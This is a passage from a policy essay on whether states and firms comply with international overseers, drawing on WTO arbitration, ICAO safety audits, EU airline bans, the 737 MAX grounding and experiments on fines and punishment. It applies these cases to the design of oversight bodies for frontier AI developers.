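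Changed interests fit the timing and the later behaviour best, with the complaints about overreach as a real but secondary cause. Those complaints probably helped the policy survive three changes of president, because they gave officials who still supported the WTO a reason to go along with the blockade. The United States still keeps some habits of deference. At the November meeting where it again refused to fill the vacancies, it also presented a status report on a steel dispute that Japan brought in 1999, as it has done for years to explain why it has not complied.

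### The members that built a substitute

In 2020, the EU and a group of other members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) to replace the missing court among themselves. They use an old WTO clause that lets two members settle a dispute by arbitration. Participants promise in advance to take any appeal against a panel's ruling to arbitrators and to accept their decision. The full membership does not have to vote on the result, so the United States cannot block it.

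By March 2026, the WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement (MPIA) had 34 participants, counting the EU's 27 countries as one, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026). They include China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. When Viet Nam joined in October 2025, participants accounted for 59.5 per cent of world trade (Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*, 2025).

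They have seldom needed the arbitrators. The first award, in 2022, settled a dispute between the EU and Colombia over duties on frozen fries. In the second, in July 2025, arbitrators ruled against China over court orders that stopped owners of technology patents from suing in other countries. Several other disputes ended without an appeal. That is a reasonable result for such a court, since a losing party that knows it cannot escape the ruling has less reason to appeal in order to delay it.

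Pelc's study suggests that participants joined mainly for what they could win. Countries were more likely to join if other participants had put up barriers to their exports, which they might now challenge. Having many barriers of their own did not deter them. Pelc also finds that participants later imposed fewer harmful measures on one another, and that this effect grew with time. Countries that join may already be on better terms than those that stay out, so the arrangement may not be the only cause.

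The design also addresses American complaints about procedure. It sets tighter deadlines, limits the length of documents and encourages arbitrators to decide only the issues they need to. The founders dropped an early clause that would have given the awards something like the force of precedent. The United States still called the arrangement an "ersatz Appellate Body" and questioned its legality. Meeting these procedural objections seems to have done little to win over the United States once it no longer wanted binding appeals.

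Most participants, then, think a court is worth having even without its most powerful founder. WTO panels still treat the old Appellate Body's decisions as authoritative, according to IISD's *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, although nobody can now overrule a panel for departing from them. This seems to reflect more than a calculation about the next case, though exporters also value predictable rules.

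Since 2021, EU law has allowed the bloc to retaliate against a country that appeals a WTO ruling to the defunct Appellate Body and refuses arbitration. That threat is easier to make against Indonesia than against the United States, which can respond with its own tariffs.

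## Whether aviation standards are followed only when they are cheap

The EU has used a similar threat in aviation since 2006, against many more countries. It closes its airspace to airlines that fall short of the safety standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. If a government supervises its airlines badly enough, the EU bans all of them. ICAO itself cannot ground an aircraft or fine anyone, yet flying has become very safe. According to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, airliners had four fatal accidents in about 38 million flights in 2025. But most of the standards require things airlines already have good reason to do, since a crash can ruin an airline. ICAO's influence is easier to judge from standards that are expensive or politically awkward to follow.

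### How a standard reaches an airline

ICAO's standards rest on the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, and cover subjects from pilots' licences to runway lights. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and typically takes about two years to turn a proposal into a new one. The last step is a vote in its Council, made up of 36 governments that the full membership elects every three years. A standard needs a two-thirds majority and, according to *ICAO Amendment Process*, takes effect about four months after the Council session unless most member states object.

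A government that cannot or will not follow a standard can keep its own rule without breaking the convention, but Article 38 requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its rule differs. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* notes that this duty does not extend to recommended practices. Rejecting a rule legally is harder under the NPT and WTO law. However, if a country's requirements are less strict than ICAO's minimum standards, Article 33 does not oblige other states to recognise its licences and airworthiness certificates.

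Suppose the ICAO Council decides that airliners must carry a new warning device. Each national aviation authority writes the requirement into its regulations. An airline must then show that its aircraft have the device, or it cannot get or keep the operating certificate it needs to sell tickets. Inspectors check periodically and can fine the airline or suspend its certificate if the device is missing. ICAO audits the national authority, not the airline. Trager and colleagues propose the same arrangement for AI, with a body that certifies states rather than companies.

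### Good laws and weak enforcement

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. A country's score is the share of applicable questions that it answers satisfactorily. The global average rose from 62.5 per cent in 2014 to 68.7 per cent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, and reached 69 per cent in 2025.

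The average hides a large gap between passing laws and enforcing them. These are the average scores at the end of 2024, in per cent:

| Region | Aviation law | Surveillance of airlines and other licence holders | Resolving safety problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| Middle East | 83.7 | 68.0 | 60.9 |
| Western and Central Africa | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |
| South America | 78.3 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
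| North and Central America and the Caribbean | 74.5 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 73.5 | 46.4 | 37.6 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0 | 62.5 | 57.1 |
| World | 78.3 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

Western and Central Africa nearly matches Europe on paper, but its governments score only half as well as European ones at getting problems fixed.

Scores also vary by subject, from a high of 82.5 per cent for the airworthiness of aircraft to a low of 56.1 per cent for accident investigation. One likely reason is that insurers and leasing companies also insist on well-maintained aircraft, whereas much of the benefit of a good accident investigation goes to other countries' airlines.

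Some of the gap between law and practice comes from a lack of capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. ICAO reports that 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because the industry pays better. But staffing can't be the whole explanation. The global score for qualified staff rose by 14.7 points between 2014 and 2024, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only two points. About 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for escalating penalties against an airline that ignores a warning. New inspectors may need years to make a difference, but a government may also hesitate to ground an airline that it owns or that connects its remote towns.

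ICAO has trouble finding out how widely states depart from its standards. Only a little over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying their differences and reporting them under Article 38, so a state that has filed none may be following every standard or may never have checked.

Countries that improve can slip back. ICAO compared successive audits of the same states over ten years and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the net gain of 4.9 points as a sign that auditing works, but scores fell in 44 per cent of cases, so auditing has not made good oversight permanent.

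Some large score increases may also overstate improvement. LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 per cent in April 2026. The second figure came from a mission to check whether Nigeria had fixed problems auditors had already found, and such a mission is less likely than a full audit to uncover new ones. According to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), auditors identified 2,862 problems worldwide in 2025 and closed 985. ICAO now trains its auditors to distinguish procedures that exist on paper from those that inspectors use.

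### Who closes the market

ICAO's own way of sanctioning countries is to publish their audit scores and mark the worst cases with a "significant safety concern". The label is a warning about a government's supervision and, according to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, does not necessarily indicate a fault in any particular airline.

The United States and the EU add penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which calls ICAO standards "presumptively binding", has rated foreign aviation authorities since the 1990s. The FAA says it assesses countries whose airlines fly or want to fly to the United States, or want to sell seats under an American airline's flight code. Its *IASA Results Definitions* sets out two ratings, Category 1 for authorities that meet ICAO standards and Category 2 for those that don't. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing routes to the United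 States but cannot add new ones.

The EU created its list of banned airlines after separate national bans failed. In 2005, some member states banned a foreign airline that others still allowed in. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) reports that the airline flew to the nearest airports that would accept it and took its passengers the rest of the way by bus. The airline's home country retaliated against carriers from the states that had banned it. After a series of crashes that August, the EU adopted a common ban.

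Before banning an airline, the European Commission sends the airline its evidence, allows at least ten working days for a reply and offers a hearing before a committee of member states. By 2019, the committee had approved every proposal unanimously. European inspectors also assess how well the airline's government supervises it. According to a regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, inspectors who visited TAAG Angola Airlines in April 2025 reported 15 shortcomings and concluded that Angola's aviation authority had not fully supervised the airline.

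In mid-2026, Europe's list of banned airlines held 154 carriers, according to Travel Tomorrow. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia, and the rest were six other airlines. A ban also raises an airline's insurance costs, and some countries outside Europe unofficially copy it. In a survey cited by Travel Tomorrow, only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline.

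Barring airlines from Europe is mostly coercion, because they would be free to seek customers there if nobody had a demand to make of them. Europe gives up unusually little by doing it. The Commission estimated that running the committee cost about €2 million over ten years, and few Europeans would notice the absence of an airline from Kyrgyzstan. The threat is therefore easy to believe, unlike a threat to shut down a model that hospitals and armed forces rely on.

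ICAO's standards also make the ban easier to defend. *Legality of the European Union flight ban towards Indonesian airlines* (2014) argues that the EU acted unilaterally and violated the Chicago Convention's principles. The Commission answers that it asks foreign airlines only to meet the international standards their governments have already accepted. The WTO's steel ruling helped the EU in much the same way in 2003, by making a European penalty a way to enforce a common rule.

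### Whether the bans improved oversight

The Commission hired consultants for its 2019 evaluation, which used documents, interviews, surveys and three case studies. Its best numbers come from surprise inspections of foreign aircraft at airports. An inspection's score is higher when inspectors find more problems or more serious ones. The average score fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in early 2018.

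A ban can lower this average without making any airline safer. Suppose inspectors check ten airlines equally often, and eight score 0.8 while two score 5. The average is 1.64. If the EU bans the two worst, it falls to 0.8. The actual decline was steepest in the first three years, when the EU was removing the worst airlines, so this effect probably explains part of the large apparent improvement. European passengers were still safer, but passengers in the banned countries may not have been.

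The case studies are better evidence of reform, though the evaluators chose countries that had already come off the list. In Kazakhstan, air safety became a political priority for several years after the EU banned the country's airlines, and officials there credited the ban. Indonesia rose from 151st to 55th in ICAO's audit rankings, and the EU cleared its last banned airlines in June 2018, according to EEAS's *EU lifts air ban on all Indonesian airlines* (2018).

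By mid-2018, seven countries had left the list, but others had been on it since 2006. Passport News reports that Kyrgyzstan came off only in 2026, after almost 20 years and a reform that cut its operators from 21 to eight. A ban probably works best on a country that wants European routes and can afford inspectors. The Commission also found that some managers moved their aircraft and staff to another country and started a new airline, which the Commission then had to investigate.

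The evaluation could not easily measure how many bans were avoided. The Commission investigated many more airlines than it banned, and it sends governments confidential warnings before it opens a formal case. If those governments improve their oversight, the threat of a ban has worked even though no airline was added to the list.

Mexico's record suggests that pressure can bring a government into compliance without keeping it there. In 2010 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States (Werfelman, 2010). Mexico regained its rating within months. The FAA downgraded it again in May 2021 (Flight Safety Foundation, *Safety News in Brief*, 2021), and Mexico took more than two years to regain the rating.

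Better compliance is associated with fewer deaths. In *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a regression designed for counts of rare events and found a relationship between states' compliance with ICAO standards and airline fatalities. In an earlier thesis, Spence (2013) reported that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its aviation industry. This doesn't prove that the standards reduced deaths, because a government that takes audits seriously may also have better airports and pilots.

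None of this work compares countries that faced a ban with similar countries that did not. It suggests that closing a rich market leads some governments to reform, but it does not show how many would have reformed without a ban.

### Russia keeps the aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines were flying more than 400 airliners leased from foreign companies. EU sanctions required European lessors to end their contracts by 28 March. Bermuda and Ireland, where most of these aircraft were registered, suspended the airworthiness certificates because they could no longer check that the aircraft were safe. Following the rules would have grounded a large part of Russia's fleet.

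On 14 March 2022, President Putin signed a law that let Russian airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on Russia's own register without the owners' consent. The Chicago Convention does not allow an aircraft to be validly registered in two states at once. The EU responded in April by adding 21 Russian airlines to its safety list, and the European Commission's *EU updates Air Safety List* (2024) still attributed the bans to "serious safety deficiencies". But the EU had already closed its airspace to all Russian airlines in February 2022, so the listing added almost nothing to the penalty and gave Russia little reason to comply.

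ICAO published a significant safety concern about Russia in 2022. That October, Russia won 80 votes for a Council seat, six fewer than it needed, and it fell short again in 2025. Losing the seat was embarrassing and took away Russia's vote on new standards, but it did not make Russia return the aircraft.

Russia complied more where other states could penalize it for not complying. Foreign courts could seize the aircraft if they landed abroad, so airlines used them mainly at home and on routes to friendly countries. According to Russian press reports, even China refused entry to aircraft with two registrations. From 2023, Russian companies paid foreign lessors for many of the aircraft, including $645 million for 17 Aeroflot jets and some spare engines. The payments let airlines use those aircraft abroad with less fear of losing them, which was a good commercial reason to put their registrations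 in order. Respect for ICAO's authority may have played some part, but these events can be explained without it.

### The ruling on MH17

On 17 July 2014, a Russian-made missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. The Chicago Convention forbids states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In March 2022, the Netherlands and Australia brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council, which adopts standards and can also decide disputes about the convention.

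Russia denied responsibility and argued that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected that objection in 2023, and Russia walked out of the proceedings in June 2024. In May 2025, the Council found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between governments. The Netherlands and Australia wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparations.

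Russia rejected the finding and appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Under the convention, an appeal suspends a Council decision of this kind until the court rules, so Russia could delay the consequences by using a procedure it had agreed to, much as losing states do at the WTO. The appeal is weak evidence of deference. By Hurd's test, appealing rather than ignoring the decision might suggest that Russia felt it had to answer to the rule, but the appeal required little of Russia and postponed any obligation to pay.

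The Council's technical reputation was of limited help in this dispute because its members are governments rather than judges, and many had already taken sides over the war. A state that trusts ICAO on runway widths has no particular reason to trust the Council's governments to decide who fired a missile. The Council can still put an official finding on record, which the victims' families had wanted for years. If the finding is upheld on appeal and Russia defies it, the convention requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's vote, a small penalty for a country that has already lost its Council seat.

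### An emissions rule that costs little and still divides states

Aviation's climate rules are a better case than the war for separating the effect of cost from that of politics. In 2012, the EU began charging airlines for the emissions of every flight to or from Europe, including the part outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to take part, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government shield American airlines from the charge. The EU suspended the charge for these flights that November, while ICAO worked on a global scheme.

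The result was CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation, which ICAO members agreed in 2016. Airlines buy credits from projects that cut emissions elsewhere. The amount depends on how far emissions on all the routes in the scheme exceed a baseline, which is now 85 per cent of their 2019 level:

*credits an airline buys* = its emissions × (total emissions − baseline) / total emissions.

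Complying with the rule is cheap for now. Suppose an airline emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide on these routes and total emissions are high enough to make the fraction 15 per cent. It has to buy 150,000 credits, which would cost $3 million at $20 each. The fuel would cost about $250 million at $800 a tonne, so the credits add a little over 1 per cent to the fuel bill.

The scheme also protects airlines from unfair competition, since it exempts every airline on a route unless the countries at both ends take part. Even so, participation is voluntary until the end of 2026. About 130 states have volunteered, including most rich ones, but China, India, Brazil and Russia have not. From January 2027, the scheme is due to cover all countries with a large share of international aviation.

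Fairness as well as cost helps explain why China and India held back. Both have argued that countries that industrialised earlier should carry more of the burden, and that a baseline set in 2019 penalises airlines that are still growing. These arguments also suit the countries that make them, as Brazil's did when it refused the Additional Protocol. A growing airline might reasonably worry about 2035 as well, when the fraction could be 40 per cent and credits much more expensive. At that fraction and $100 a credit, the same airline would pay $40 million.

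The EU used access to its market in both this dispute and the safety bans, with very different results. One explanation is that Kazakhstan lacked the power to retaliate that China and the United States had. Another is that the bans have more authority because they enforce ICAO's standards, while the 2012 charge applied a European rule to flights over other countries and the open sea. The two explanations are hard to separate without a case in which the EU enforced an ICAO standard against China or the United States at real cost to their airlines. CORSIA could provide one after 2027 if China stays out. But China could also file a difference under Article 38, and the EU would then be punishing it for using a right the convention gives it.

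### Three days in March 2019

Aviation authorities also defer to one another. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, most foreign regulators accepted much of its work instead of repeating it. This saved them a great deal of effort, but it made sense only if they trusted the FAA's judgement.

A 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond if the flight controls malfunctioned in the same way, and let the aircraft keep flying. Foreign regulators generally followed its lead. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU acted on 12 March, while the FAA was still insisting it had no basis to order a grounding. Canada followed on the morning of 13 March, and the United States grounded the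 aircraft that afternoon, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

Nobody forced the other regulators to follow the FAA in 2018 or to stop in 2019. Commercial interest could explain the decisions of China, which was in a trade war with the United States and developing a rival airliner, and Europe, the home of Airbus. But Singapore and Australia had no large aircraft manufacturer to protect. The cost of grounding didn't determine who moved first either. China acted first even though its airlines had nearly 100 of the aircraft, more than those of any other country. The best explanation is that regulators had trusted the FAA's expertise, but after the second crash they no longer trusted it enough to risk another crash.

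They had not known how much the FAA relied on Boeing's judgement. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had led software called MCAS to push the nose down. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) says the suspected root cause was the FAA's lack of oversight of the software's development, much of which it had delegated to Boeing. Under the older system, Boeing paid the engineers who checked its designs for the FAA, but they reported directly to the agency. Under the newer one, Boeing also selected and managed them. In its discussion of the crashes, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites internal surveys in which 39 per cent of the employees who represented the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns.

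The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after changes to the software and to pilot training. This time, Europe's regulator carried out its own review and test flights instead of simply accepting the FAA's decision. It added some requirements and approved the aircraft ten weeks after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. The European regulator has since looked more closely at Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X, including its flight controls, before deciding whether to certify it.

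## Whether pressure weakens willing compliance

Before the second 737 MAX crash, foreign regulators accepted the FAA's judgement without being threatened. An AI oversight body would want that kind of willing deference, but it would probably also want penalties for developers that refuse. Those penalties may make developers less willing to defer. A company delays a launch if *p* × *F* + *L* > *G*, where *L* is the money its managers would give up rather than defy the body. This condition treats *L* as fixed, but if a fine makes the managers feel less obliged to comply, raising *F* lowers *L*.

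Suppose the managers would give up $30 million to respect an order that carries no fine. The body then adds a fine with an expected cost of $10 million. The managers start to treat delay as a business decision, and *L* falls to $5 million. The company used to release early only if that was worth more than $30 million, but now it does so for anything over $15 million. A fine backfires whenever it lowers *L* by more than the fine's expected cost. A fine could also raise *L*, for example by convincing the managers that their rivals have to obey too.

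### A fine for late parents

The best-known evidence that fines can backfire comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how many parents collected their children late in each of 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the parents' contract set no penalty for lateness. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, and they dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

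| Average late collections per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say their data cannot show which is right. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher's kindness until the fine turned her time into something they could buy. Or they may have been selfish all along and held back because they didn't know whether the centre might do something serious, such as expel the child. They then learned from the fine that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels.

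Only the explanation based on guilt involves willing compliance. If parents were only afraid of something worse than the fine, the fine replaced a vague threat with a mild one and didn't weaken any sense of obligation. A law that caps fines for AI developers could have the same effect on a company that had feared losing its licence.

Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, tried to isolate the moral explanation. They paid people in advance for a task, and anyone who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The contracts carried no fine, a low fine, or a fine proportional to the extra work, with any fine going to the partner. Average performance was the same under all three, but fines made people who cared about others perform worse and selfish people perform better. When the fine went to the experimenters instead, so that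 nobody could see it as compensation for the partner, the people who cared about others complied more.

Other attempts have not reproduced the Haifa result. In an online survey version of the day-care problem, people said a fine would make them late less often, and they returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. They were only predicting their own behaviour, so a real fine in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine is stronger evidence against the Haifa result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimate that late collections at the town's 32 children's centres fell from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, after the fine began.

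Asnières had spent a year designing its fine with a group that included parents and staff. The town explained to families that lateness disrupted the staff's lives. The charge ran from €1 to €10 per quarter-hour, depending on family income, and the town could exclude children whose parents kept coming late. Any of these features might explain the improvement. There was no comparison group, and the 2012 figure is an estimate from the 11 centres that kept usable records. At those centres, late collections between January and May fell by 42 per cent overall but rose at three.

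### Treaties that enforce themselves

The lawyers Robert Scott and Paul Stephan apply a similar idea to treaties. Some agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that the parties rely on their own responses to one another, such as ending cooperation with a cheat. Others give a court or arbitrator power to compel the parties. Scott and Stephan argue in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* that the two methods can conflict, so adding a court sometimes makes an agreement less valuable. They think national courts are generally right not to enforce a treaty unless its drafters clearly wanted them to. They go further in *The Limits of Leviathan*, arguing that private parties already bring too many complaints under international law.

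Pressure might weaken willing compliance during a pause in AI development between the United States and China. If no court could punish either country, each would learn something about the other's intentions from every month of restraint. If a court could impose a ruinous fine, the same restraint might reflect only fear of the fine. The two governments would learn less about each other and have less to rely on if the court failed.

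The evidence for the argument comes partly from studies of contracts between individuals, and Scott and Stephan acknowledge that states make decisions differently. The arms treaties at the end of the Cold War fit their view, though Downs and colleagues would question how much those treaties required beyond what states would have done anyway. The argument also has limited relevance to an AI body that cannot coerce its strongest member. It is more relevant to the host state, which can easily add penalties to a voluntary arrangement with its own developers.

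### Punishment as reassurance

Penalties look better in experiments where people punish one another. For *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could keep them or contribute to a common project. Every unit contributed paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6 units. In half the rounds, students could spend one unit to take three away from another member. The groups changed after every round, so nobody who punished a free rider could profit from that person's later behaviour.

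Students punished free riders anyway, and contributions rose. About 78 per cent of students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units in the last round with punishment, while about 76 per cent contributed five or fewer in the last round without it. In sessions that began with punishment, contributions fell as soon as Fehr and Gächter removed it, so punishment had evidently not created a lasting sense of duty. The students may have contributed because they feared punishment or because they expected others to contribute, and removing punishment took away both reasons.

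Expectations about others are central to the political scientist Margaret Levi's account of taxation, *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988). She calls tax payment "quasi-voluntary" because most people choose to pay, but the government punishes those it catches refusing. She argues that people are willing to pay as long as they believe that the government will keep its side of the bargain and that other people will pay too. Penalties help by assuring willing taxpayers that they are not being exploited. If a government lets rich people avoid tax, it loses that revenue and also some of the goodwill of other taxpayers.

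In the earlier assurance problem, a developer held back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. Suppose it puts that chance at 40 per cent, so it races. If a penalty for cheating raises its estimate to 70 per cent, it will hold back, even if it could escape the penalty. The penalty deters the rival, and the developer then does what it already wanted to do.

The benefits of punishment vary widely between societies, and in some they are weak or absent. They also depend on good information. In *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016) let people punish each other based on unreliable reports of what others had contributed, and group members often punished those who had cooperated. Giving one person the sole power to punish stopped this but did not increase cooperation. AI inspectors would also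 work from uncertain evidence, so a central authority might protect honest developers from wrongful punishment without making the others more honest.

### Elected monitors in Uganda

How an enforcer got the job may matter to the people who must live under it. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, tested this with 1,541 farmers from 50 communities in Uganda who already belonged to associations that sold their crops together. The farmers played in groups of about ten. In each round, each farmer received ten coins, together worth about half a day's wage, and could contribute some or all of them to a shared pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the group.

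Some groups played six rounds without punishment. Others played two rounds and then received a monitor, who could spend one coin to take three from a player who had contributed too little. Half of these groups had a monitor chosen by lottery, and the rest elected one by secret ballot. The monitor gained nothing from higher contributions and never faced re-election.

Grossman (2011), in *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*, reports that farmers contributed 15.0 per cent more under a randomly chosen monitor, and 25.4 per cent more under an elected one, than in groups with no monitor. The difference between the two kinds of monitor appeared in the first round after their selection, before either had punished anyone. Farmers punished by an elected monitor raised their next contribution by almost a full coin, compared with 0.57 coins for those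 punished by a random one.

Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy. The farmers elected monitors who were more often male, wealthy and well educated, but these traits did not predict contributions. Before taking office, elected monitors had been less generous than randomly chosen ones. They punished no more often, though some evidence suggests they expected higher contributions. However, Grossman treats greater obedience as the sign of legitimacy in the experiment, so the reasoning is again circular. Asking the farmers whether they thought the monitor had a right to punish them would have been a better test.

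Elections can also work by putting better people in charge. In *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, Hamman, Weber and Woon let groups elect someone to decide everyone's contribution. The groups reached full contributions mainly because they chose public-spirited leaders and replaced those who fell short. In some cases, though, a bare majority exploited the others. A majority could do the same in an AI oversight body whose members elected its leaders.

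The effect of penalties also depends on the enforcer's own interests. The review *Punishment* describes an experiment in Liberia in which leaders' penalties increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from imposing penalties. An oversight body that paid its inspectors out of the fines they collected would likewise invite suspicion about their motives.

### The same fine, chosen or imposed

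People may also respond differently to a rule because they chose it. Groups that vote for a fine probably contain more cooperative people to begin with, so comparing them with groups that reject it cannot isolate the effect of choosing. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem in an experiment with 276 students at Brown University. In groups of four, the students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs. They then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperating partner. A computer randomly determined whether a group's votes would count or be overridden by the computer's own selection, and the students were told which had happened.

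In the next round, 82 per cent of students who had voted for the fine cooperated when it resulted from the vote, but only 58 per cent did when the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against the fine, the figures were 41 and 42 per cent. At first, choosing the rule increased cooperation only among its supporters. Opponents also cooperated more under a fine chosen by vote for a few later rounds, partly because they had met more cooperative partners, but the difference then faded.

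The fine changed the game from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem. It cut the payoff from cheating a cooperative partner from 60 points to 48, slightly less than the 50 from mutual cooperation. But cooperating with someone who cheated still paid only 10 points, so a selfish student would cooperate only if about 94 per cent sure that the other would too. A vote may have helped supporters to expect cooperation. *The Democracy Effect* confirms the result with a different statistical method. It reports no such effect in another experiment, where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. This suggests that voting helps most when people need to trust one another, though the two experiments differed in other ways.

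Compulsion sometimes works better than consent. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups by how they had played an earlier game. Both kinds of group contributed a great deal under imposed rules with high penalties, but uncooperative groups failed to reach high cooperation when they could vote on their own rules. However, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, found that groups could sustain cooperation by voluntarily handing their power to punish to particular members. Those who gave up the power were cooperators who did not want to punish others themselves. Frontier developers that sincerely want restraint might do the same, but those determined to race would probably adopt weak rules.

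### When a penalty acts as a price

These findings can be reconciled if a penalty has three effects. It adds an expected cost, *p* × *F*. It may reduce the sense of obligation by an amount *D*. And it may make restraint more attractive by an amount *A*, because people expect others to comply. The penalty improves compliance when

*p* × *F* + *A* > *D*.

A small, arbitrary penalty does little to deter people or assure them that others will comply. It may also offend them, and they treat it as a fee for breaking the rule. A penalty that people regard as fair, and that applies to everyone, can give them that assurance without weakening their sense of obligation. Tyler's findings on fair procedure support this distinction. An order against a single developer with no published reasons, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, does little to assure the developer that its rivals will comply.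 Iran after the strikes is a more extreme case, since its leaders may expect attacks whether or not they admit inspectors.

A penalty is large or small relative to what the violation is worth. The fine at Brown was 12 points, about 24 cents, but it exceeded the 10-point gain from cheating. In Haifa, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the 10-shekel fine was a reasonable price for half an hour of care. By this standard, a $1.5 billion fine is small for a release worth $5 billion.

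The evidence supports the role of assurance better than the claim about prices. Contributions in Uganda rose before monitors had punished anyone, and the voting effect at Brown appeared where people depended on one another. But fear of future punishment could explain part of the Ugandan increase. A penalty can also backfire even when it is general and certain. The Haifa fine applied to every parent at a centre, and parents knew the staff would notice lateness. None of these experiments varied the penalty's size, fairness and generality separately.

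Calling a penalty a price does not always make it a bad deterrent either. In the *Fee vs Fine* experiment, people could take money but faced a penalty. A fee they had to pay beforehand reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same value imposed afterwards had no significant overall effect. Kornhauser and colleagues' results suggest that the effect may also depend on whether the payment looks like compensation that settles the matter. An AI body could avoid that impression by requiring a developer to withdraw the model as well as pay the fine.

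### From students and farmers to governments and firms

The sums in these experiments were modest. Half a day's wage matters to a Ugandan farmer, but experiments at that scale provide little evidence about whether a company would give up billions of dollars to follow a rule it had helped to choose. A sense of obligation strong enough to change a small contribution might not outweigh a gain of that size.

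Group size carries over better, at least for developers, because only a few companies train frontier models, and a group of four or ten people resembles them more closely than it resembles the UN's 193 members. However, companies can lobby against the enforcer or move work to another country, which the farmers and students could not do. *Elections and Collective Action* warns that results from new, artificial settings may not hold where elections replace an established way of choosing leaders. That caution applies more to an old institution than to an AI body, which would have no customs to replace.

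Turnover is a bigger problem for governments. At Brown, the same students who voted for the fine then had to decide whether to cooperate. A president who inherits an AI treaty may have campaigned against it, which would make them more like the students who voted no. To keep the benefit of consent, the body might have to let members renew their commitment periodically, which would also give them regular chances to leave.

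Organisations divide decisions among people with different motives. A company's finance director may treat a fine as a price from the start, so a large fine should encourage compliance without destroying much willingness. The engineers are more like the people in Kornhauser and colleagues' experiment who cared about their partners. They might willingly report flaws to inspectors, but if the oversight body fined the company for each one, their managers would soon tell them to stop.

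## Whether companies follow overseers that cannot compel them

Several existing overseers of AI companies cannot fine them. An engineer can report a flaw to a private evaluator or a government testing institute without exposing her employer to a fine, so fear of fines doesn't keep staff silent. But companies can also ignore these overseers. The American nuclear power industry set up private oversight after a disaster in 1979, and the chemical industry did the same after one in 1984, with very different results.

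### The chemical industry's velvet glove

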